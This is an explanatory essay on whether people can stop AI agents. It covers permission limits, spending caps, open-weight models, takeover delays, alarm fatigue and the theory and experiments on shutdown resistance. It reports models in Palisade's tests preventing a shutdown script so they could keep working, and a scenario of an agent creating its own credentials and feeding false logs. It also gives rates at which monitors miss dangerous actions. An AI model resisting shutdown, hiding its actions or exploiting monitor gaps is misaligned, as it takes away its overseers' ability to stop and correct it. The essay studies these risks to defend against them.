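The simplest precaution is to limit the tools and permissions an agent could misuse. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking whether a task really needs each tool, considering every action the tool would allow, and restricting permissions to the minimum. The payments agent, for example, needs to pay existing suppliers but not to change their bank details, so its login should not allow those changes.

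Short-lived credentials limit how long a stop can take. Suppose an agent makes 100 transfers an hour, averaging 2,000 euros, and the bank accepts any credential that hasn't expired. If credentials last an hour, the agent could send up to 200,000 euros after someone orders a halt, and about 100,000 on average. If they last five minutes, it could send at most about 17,000 euros. But shorter-lived credentials need more frequent renewal, so a brief fault in the renewal service is more likely to interrupt legitimate payments.

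A spending limit works even when nobody has noticed a problem. If the bank pays out no more than 300,000 euros a day, a fault that begins on Friday evening can cost at most 1.2 million euros (four days' limits) by Monday evening, however fast the agent runs. The limit should cover all the company's agents together, because ten sub-agents with separate limits could spend ten times as much. It also has to be high enough for the busiest legitimate day, so an agent can still waste a lot of money on a quiet one.

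Staged commits separate preparing an action from carrying it out. The agent could prepare payments all day, and a separate program could hold them until four o'clock and then release them. If someone halts the agent at three, nothing has left the bank. Staging would have helped with the interrupted batch of sixty payments described earlier. The company could also give each payment a permanent number based on the invoice, so the bank would reject the payment if a restarted agent sent it again. Staging adds a delay of a few hours, which hardly matters for invoices but would make it useless for a trading program.

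Rollback means restoring an earlier state. It works well for the company's books if there is a backup the agent cannot alter, but not for completed payments or sent emails. The actions hardest to reverse should therefore come last. The agent could update a draft of the books immediately, release payments in the afternoon, and wait until the bank has confirmed them before telling suppliers that money is coming.

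### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A company that runs its payments agent on such a model, on its own server, has more control over the agent than a customer of a hosted model does. The company can end the program, disconnect the server from the network or unplug it without asking anyone.

Stopping a copy is difficult for anyone except the person running it. If that person refuses to stop it or cannot be found, the developer has no account to close, and removing the weights from a website does not affect existing copies. Konig argues that the June order could only reach models with "an owner to call", which open-weight models lack. The hardware is also hard to find. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous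 and less visible than those that could have produced it.

Copies of unpublished models can also end up beyond their developers' control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model's weights, adapts them for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the running agent. Nobody can revoke all the credentials, because no complete list of them exists.

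In this scenario people know which building the agent is in, so shutting down the machines could work. Colgan and colleagues concede that this probably wouldn't work if the agent could set itself up elsewhere faster than people could detect it and issue an order. At Hugging Face the agents got into other organisations' systems, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could halt them once it decided to. An agent that had also copied its weights to other people's machines would have been much harder to stop.

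### Cutting power or the internet

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop the AI systems running in it, because data centres have their own generators. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that when a fire disabled an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days. A power company that disconnects a data centre therefore still needs the operator to turn off the generators, and an operator willing to do that could have shut down the machines directly. Disconnection is meant for cases in which the operator refuses or is unable to act, but then the generators are likely to keep running, which is why Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop".

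*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three even larger measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The scenario is an AI system that threatens a catastrophe and has spread, or will soon spread, around the world.

One option is to shut down the internet by manipulating the rules that route its traffic, disrupting the system that translates website names into addresses, or physically disconnecting equipment. Vermeer found major technical barriers to all three methods and thought they were unlikely to be fully effective. Undersea cables carry 97 percent of the world's internet traffic, according to *How to kill a rogue AI*, but there are too many cables and alternative routes for cutting them to be feasible. A shutdown would also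 disrupt essential services everywhere. It would mainly hinder an AI system from spreading and coordinating, since copies already installed in data centres could keep running offline.

Another option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses strong enough to damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would exceed three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the power grid around it failed. People would then have lost much of what they needed to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions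 for the start of a war.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the dangerous one or compete with it for computing resources. These programs could be far more precise than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are speculative so far, and people might lose control of them too.

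## Can a person stop the system in time?

A person with a working off switch may still use it too late. People stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails, so they miss the moment when it does. By then they have lost track of what it was doing, and they may no longer be good at the work they have to take over.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described these problems in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that engineers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

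### What automation does to the operator

Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

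Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't get that time to prepare. A clerk called in on a Saturday to deal with the payments agent would need to find out which batch it was on, which suppliers had complained and what a normal Saturday looks like.

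Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual to control. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

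Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

### China Airlines Flight 006

This happened on the flight that Dietterich and Horvitz cite in their warning about handovers from autopilots. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles lost power in one of its outer engines at 41,000 feet. The NTSB, which investigated the accident, did not consider the power loss an emergency in itself (*China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report*, 1986). The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and both had continued safely to their destinations.

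With less thrust on the right, the plane tended to roll right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, which the autopilot could not use. Instead, the autopilot kept the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel further and further left, eventually by about 23 degrees. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and was watching the airspeed fall. For most of that time, the other instruments showed little sign of trouble.

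After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the plane had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right, and he had not noticed. It fell into cloud, where the pilots became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, less than two and a half minutes after switching off the autopilot. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

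It was after two in the morning in Taipei, and the investigators considered whether fatigue or boredom had impaired the captain. They concluded that he had been alert but distracted, and had relied too much on the autopilot. The accident is therefore better evidence that automation hides what is happening than that attention fades. The autopilot's off switch worked, but the plane was already rolling out of control when the captain used it. His training manual advised correcting with the rudder before disengaging the autopilot.

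### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of this research, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take control. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and nearly 600 metres in 19.79.

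*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies. Drivers tended to respond sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They tended to respond more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

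These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the drivers knew they were in an experiment, that averages hide the slowest drivers, and that a quick takeover may still be a bad one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Real cars may give much less warning. In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before the car left the lane.

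A driver can look up and see the road, but someone taking over from an AI agent has to read what it has been doing, which could easily take as long as the plant operators' half-hour. An agent making 100 transfers an hour would make 50 more in that time. When halting the system is safe, people should therefore stop it before looking for the fault, whereas Knight Capital's staff looked for the fault first.

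### Why operators ignore alarms

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. A monitor catches 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the hours when nothing is wrong. It sounds excellent, but nearly all of its alarms are false:

| In 10,000 hours | Hours | Expected alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a fault | 1 | 0.99 |
| Nothing is wrong | 9,999 | 99.99 |

Only about 1 percent of the alarms are real (0.99 of about 101). The monitor is rarely wrong in any given hour, but there are so many harmless hours that false alarms far outnumber faults.

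An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would hear about twenty alarms a year and see a real fault once every five years. There is about a 60 percent chance that the first fifty alarms are all false. Each alarm takes time to investigate, and an operator who dismisses them all unread will be right 99 times out of 100. Knight's staff seem to have dismissed warnings this way when they left 97 emails unread before the market opened.

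Catching more faults would hardly change these proportions. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent. If two monitors made independent mistakes, the company could reach that rate by sounding the alarm only when both detect a fault. But the pair would miss 2 percent of faults instead of 1.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same trade-off in a working product. Auto mode automatically approves or blocks actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check to review the actions the filter flagged cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

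### When is a stop worth its cost?

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a stop. Suppose that stopping costs C, whether or not there is a fault, and that an unstopped fault costs L. If the probability of a fault is p, carrying on costs pL on average. Stopping is cheaper when pL is greater than C:

stop when p > C/L

If a stop costs $2 million and an unstopped fault costs $200 million, the operator should stop the system whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 percent. That includes cases where the system is 98 percent likely to be working properly, since the chance of a fault is then 2 percent.

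In the example above, the probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.98 percent, just under the threshold for stopping. Stopping at every alarm would cost about $202 million per 10,000 hours and prevent losses of about $198 million. Almost any further sign of trouble, such as a supplier's complaint, would push the probability above the threshold. If the company could halt and restart the system for $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent and every alarm would justify a stop.

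The rule assumes that the stop prevents the whole loss. If the stop comes so late that it prevents only half the loss, the threshold is 2 percent.

The person at the switch may use a very different threshold from the company's. Suppose an operator dreads the blame for a missed fault four times as much as the blame for a false stop. The company might lose a hundred times as much from the fault as from the stop, but the operator can lose a job only once and may share the blame with the designers. If p is the probability of a fault, the operator will prefer to stop only when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds 20 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, the operator will carry on even though this costs the company $20 million on average, ten times as much as stopping.

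Even a correct stop can look like a mistake, because the disaster it prevented never happens. To lower this operator's threshold to 1 percent, the company would have to make a false stop about a hundred times less painful for the operator than a missed fault. In practice, that means not punishing anyone for a false stop made in good faith. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers not benefit from approving an AI agent's work, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

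### How people supervise AI agents

People are still closely involved with most agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.)

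Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Users who interrupt for these reasons are present, but they might still miss a dangerous action. The data also come from one company's product, used mostly for programming, and Anthropic's own model classified the reasons.

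A more direct test suggests that people often would not stop a dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission. The company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

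The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was justifying a change to its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

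An independent experiment also found that people miss errors and rarely realise it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

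Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they caught one in eleven. There were too few cases for the exact figures to mean much, but they suggest that seeing an agent fail does not keep people alert for long.

### Automatic triggers

If people cannot react in time, a machine can stop the system and leave people to decide when to restart it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said they should not build the plant.

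This division of work suits people better. The company chooses the threshold in advance, when nobody is under pressure, and no operator has to take the blame for a particular stop. After a stop, people have time to find out what happened before they restart the system. Anthropic's auto mode does something similar on a small scale. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

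A system's default action matters when nobody responds. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* recounts how a US Patriot missile system mistook a British jet for an enemy in 2003. The system would fire by default unless its operator overrode the decision. The operator did not do so in time, and both crewmen died.

Using an automatic trigger, like using any monitor, means trusting one machine instead of another, but the trigger can be simple enough to test. Nobody could test the payments agent on every invoice it might receive. If a program halts the agent after 200 transfers in an hour, though, engineers can test that program in an afternoon by trying it with 199, 200 and 201 transfers, with a broken clock and with no data from the bank.

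Such a trigger catches only faults that a simple rule can detect. An agent that pays credit notes as if they were invoices might never exceed 200 transfers an hour. A monitor that checks whether each payment makes sense would catch more, but it can still miss faults. Auto mode, a monitor of this kind built on a language model, missed 17 percent of the real cases. The fastest faults often show up in something easy to count, such as orders, transfers or deleted files. Subtler faults tend to do their damage more slowly, so people have more time to find them.

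### Asking people less often

Asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires with each request. The paper did not test people, but the results from Anthropic's testers allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, one of them dangerous. If it asks about all 500, the reviewer has about a 6 percent chance of stopping the dangerous one, because most requests come after the first fifty. If it asks about only the ten that look riskiest, and these include the dangerous one 80 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 14 percent, which is still low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests.

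A company can shorten the list by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these make up 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface, but about half of all the agents' actions were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The payments agent's main job is to make transfers that are hard to reverse, so its company would need a narrower rule, such as requiring approval only for payments to new suppliers or for unusually large amounts.

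People also pay more attention to larger questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. A clerk might do better with one daily list of proposed payments, with the unusual ones at the top, than with a hundred separate pop-ups. The list should draw on outside records rather than the agent's summary.

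Agents can also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. But 35 percent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11 percent were to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted systems to predict when a person will have to take over and to supply the necessary information beforehand. On Flight 006, a warning that the control wheel was nearing its limit might have given the crew the information they needed.

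### Drills

All these remedies leave people with less to do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. As Bainbridge put it, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. The captain of Flight 006 had practised engine failures in a simulator many times, but his airline did not train pilots to recover from the kind of steep roll that followed.

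Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving a break or retraining to those who don't. This would also help with false alarms. If the company in the earlier example planted one error every hundred hours, about half of all alarms would point to an error, real or planted, instead of one in a hundred. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The company could reduce that problem by telling staff about the scheme and ensuring planted errors never take effect, but people might still start to treat every alarm as a drill.

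The company could also use its regular tests of the off switch as practice, by halting the payments agent for one afternoon a month and having the clerks pay invoices by hand. The clerks would keep their skills, and the company would learn how much a stop costs, which it would otherwise have to guess when setting the threshold.

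## Would an AI system resist being switched off?

A system that pursues a goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't work towards the goal once it is off. AI researchers have made this argument since at least 2008, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect shutdown resistance. Dietterich's case for an off switch did not depend on it. But if the argument is right, a system may stop its own off switch from working. In experiments since 2025, some models have prevented a shutdown, at least while in the middle of a task. Researchers disagree about how much these results reveal.

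### The coffee robot

The AI researcher Omohundro usually explained the argument with a chess robot. In a talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that such a robot will resist being turned off unless people design it very carefully. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so one whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) said that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this argument. Some audience members, however, had stood up red in the face to object to it.

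Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used fetching coffee as his example instead of chess. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that death is not bad in itself for a coffee-fetching robot, but "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it gets back. It can disable the switch first, but the lost time reduces its reward by 0.02.

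- If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 on average.
- If it disables the switch, it earns 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

A robot that simply maximises its earnings will disable its off switch before it has served the coffee, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. After serving the coffee, it would let anyone switch it off, because disabling the switch would then reduce its earnings by 0.02 and bring no benefit.

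The result depends on how well people have protected the switch. Let p be the chance that someone tries to switch the robot off, c the cost of tampering, and q the chance that the tampering fails and the robot goes off anyway. Tampering earns 1 − q − c on average and leaving the switch alone earns 1 − p, so the robot does better by tampering when:

p > q + c

With p at 10 percent and c at 0.02, the robot gains from tampering only if tampering fails less than 8 percent of the time. A switch that the robot could defeat on half its attempts would be safe, because tampering would give the robot an expected reward of 0.48, compared with 0.90 for leaving the switch alone.

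That protection disappears once the robot learns that someone has decided to switch it off. Then p is 1, so the robot gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and trying to resist is worthwhile even if it fails 90 percent of the time. By this argument, resistance should be greatest just after people announce a shutdown, which is when most of the experiments test for it.

### What the argument assumes

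The argument applies only to a system that plans towards outcomes, knows that people can switch it off, and has some way to stop them.

| System | Does it plan towards outcomes? | Does it know of the switch? | Can it affect the switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital's Power Peg | No, it followed fixed rules | No | No |
| An ordinary chess program | Yes, but only over moves on the board | No | No |
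| The payments agent | To some extent | If someone mentions it in an email or a file | If its permissions reach that far |
| Russell's coffee robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chess programs have played far better than people for decades without resisting being switched off, because they consider only moves on the board. Omohundro's imagined chess robot is different because it also plans about the real world, where someone could unplug it.

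It is harder to say whether an agent built on a language model plans towards outcomes. The model produces text one step at a time, and some philosophers doubt that such systems are well described as having goals. But developers train these models to complete long tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked towards a result for days, using methods nobody had intended. That is probably enough planning for the coffee argument to apply.

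People have more control over the means than over the other two. An agent cannot disable its off switch, even if it plans to, without access to the machine the switch runs on.

### Instincts and competing goals

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who was then at Facebook, argued that there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people build them in. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a machine will try to preserve itself anyway, because this helps it achieve whatever objective people give it. Russell's argument is stronger, since the coffee robot does better by disabling the switch even though it has no instincts.

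A stronger objection is that a system may have other goals that count against tampering. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent does not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Omohundro also allowed for this in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), which defines a drive as a tendency that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts" it.

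The other goal would have to matter to the robot nearly as much as the coffee does. Suppose the coffee robot also loses x whenever it defeats someone's attempt to switch it off. People make that attempt 10 percent of the time, so tampering now earns 0.98 − 0.1x. This is less than 0.90 only if x is more than 0.8, so a mild preference for obedience would make no difference to what the robot did. Most people would want a robot to care much more about an order to stop than about one cup of coffee, so this requirement is less demanding than it may sound.

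Thorstad thinks that language models already understand such priorities. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer in a conversation, but not that it would act on it during a long task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had earlier made a similar point, doubting that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that a machine might well be aware of the problems and still give them no weight.

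### The power-seeking theorems

The coffee example uses one goal, which the storyteller chose. Researchers have used mathematics to find out whether the same holds for most goals. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

In one formal model, the world is a finite set of states, such as "in the left room" or "off", and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning it always takes the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

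Suppose the agent can end up in one of three states and must then stay there: off, room A or room B. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. An optimal agent goes to the state worth 3, which is "off" in two of the six cases, so it avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1 percent of cases. The agent doesn't have to dislike being off to avoid it, because staying on leads to many states and the best one is more likely to be among them.

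The theorems extend this to much more complicated worlds. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned to different states in many ways. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another action leads to, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. Being off leaves no options, so staying on is better under most reassignments. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Under most ways of scoring the game, even ones quite unlike the real score, an optimal player avoids being eaten straight away.

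They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power of a state = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V − R)

Here V is the total reward that an optimal agent can collect starting from the state, R is the reward for being there now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values the next step compared with this one. The average is over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only collect the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose the better of two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, and one that lets it choose the best of nine has a power of 0.9.

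The proofs cover only optimal agents in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe their whole environment. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that agents be optimal and finds the same tendency in a wide range of decision procedures, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another.

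### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

An AI system's goals are not chosen at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements of the rewards are more likely in practice than others. Their theorem describes what most possible goals would favour, but the company with the payments agent needs to know about the goals its agent's training produced.

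Thorstad supports this point with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with two rooms, dividing "off" into four dream states would make it the best choice in four cases out of six. Nobody would trust this as a solution to the shutdown problem, because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much the same. Thorstad argues that if an agent can recognise this, then counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. How strongly the theorem predicts resistance therefore depends partly on how finely the modeller describes being off.

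A later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar tries to account for training. They suppose that an agent has learned goals that work perfectly in every situation it met in training, and that it then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training does not determine its goals for the new states. For any goal that favours shutdown there, swapping two rewards gives an equally possible goal that favours carrying on, and more ways to carry on allow more such swaps. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this assumes training has no bearing on goals outside the training data. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never met one. He is right that current models generalise much better than the theorem allows, but they do not generalise perfectly, and an order to abandon a half-finished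 task may be rare enough in training for that to matter.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the lottery for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, but she tends to favour choices that leave her more choices later. For example, suppose she is offered a different prize on each of five days and may take only one. She will take the first day's prize only if she likes it best of the five, so there is an 80 percent chance that she will wait.

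Gallow shows that a preference for having more options need not favor survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Whether the preference favors survival therefore depends on the decision.

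Gallow finds that agents tend to keep their current desires. Suppose an agent could choose either of two outcomes if it kept its desires, but would be certain to choose the first if they were altered. Of the three possible results, two involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times in three. This matters for the off switch because people often halt a system to change it, and Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to allow that. The finding is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

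The theorems give a reason to fear shutdown resistance that doesn't depend on imagining machines as people, but they can't give the probability that any real system would resist. Gallow concludes that estimating this takes "careful empirical work".

### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen leading models simple maths problems to solve. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would start a script to shut it down. The researchers, Schlatter and colleagues, counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. They first reported such behaviour in 2025.

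Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in the great majority of trials. The researchers then varied what the instructions said about shutdown, and Thorstad gives the rates:

| Instruction about shutdown | How often models resisted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88 to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Comply with a shutdown request | 72% for Grok 4, 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 |
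| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | 67% for Grok 4 |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% for Grok 4 |

The first row is the least surprising, because the user had told the models to solve the problems and nobody had told them to accept a shutdown. A model that kept working may have been doing what it was asked. For two of the three models, adding one plain sentence telling them to accept a shutdown removed nearly all the resistance.

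Grok 4's resistance is harder to explain away, because it resisted in two-thirds of trials despite being told to comply even at the expense of the task. Thorstad notes that most of the problem lies with this one model, which people already considered unusually risky, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair description of the thirteen models, but it is less reassuring for a company that uses Grok 4.

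Palisade Research later repeated the demonstration with a physical robot. In February 2026, it reported that in simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran each version of it 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A model counted as complying only if its next action was the request that would trigger the shutdown, so a model that first tried to save its answers failed.

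| Version of the test | How often Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers read the notes the model had written to itself before acting. When it failed to comply after the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In some failures, the model had stopped making requests, apparently because it took that to be the way to accept a shutdown, but the shutdown could start only if it made one more request. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in over 500 trials.

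Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test gives little evidence of a "survival drive". They see the danger as unclear instructions leading to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They do not claim their wording would work in every situation, and they accept that there may be a mild preference for survival that the test is too crude to detect.

The perfect scores do not rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 trials. At that rate, thirty of the 10,000 companies with the same payments agent would have an agent that did not stop when told to. The threat of replacement is also an ambiguous test. Google DeepMind added it to provoke any instinct for survival, but Thorstad reads the same message as a reason for the shutdown, and a helpful model might treat making way for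 a better one as a good reason to stop.

Palisade's researchers agree with some of this. They say they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and they also think the models were mostly trying to finish the task. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* attributes the resistance to training that makes models "go hard" at tasks and so harder to interrupt. They disagree about how to fix it. Telling models that shutdown takes precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model Palisade tested, and in Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade's researchers also argue that, with enough searching, someone can find a wording that removes almost any particular behaviour, whereas they came across the resistance itself on roughly their second attempt.

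So both sides think the models resisted in order to finish the maths, as the coffee argument predicts. The robot disables its switch so that it can fetch the coffee, and has no reason to do so once the coffee is delivered. Google DeepMind's last version also matches that prediction, since the models had finished the task and all complied. The results count against an instinct for survival, but Omohundro and Russell never assumed one.

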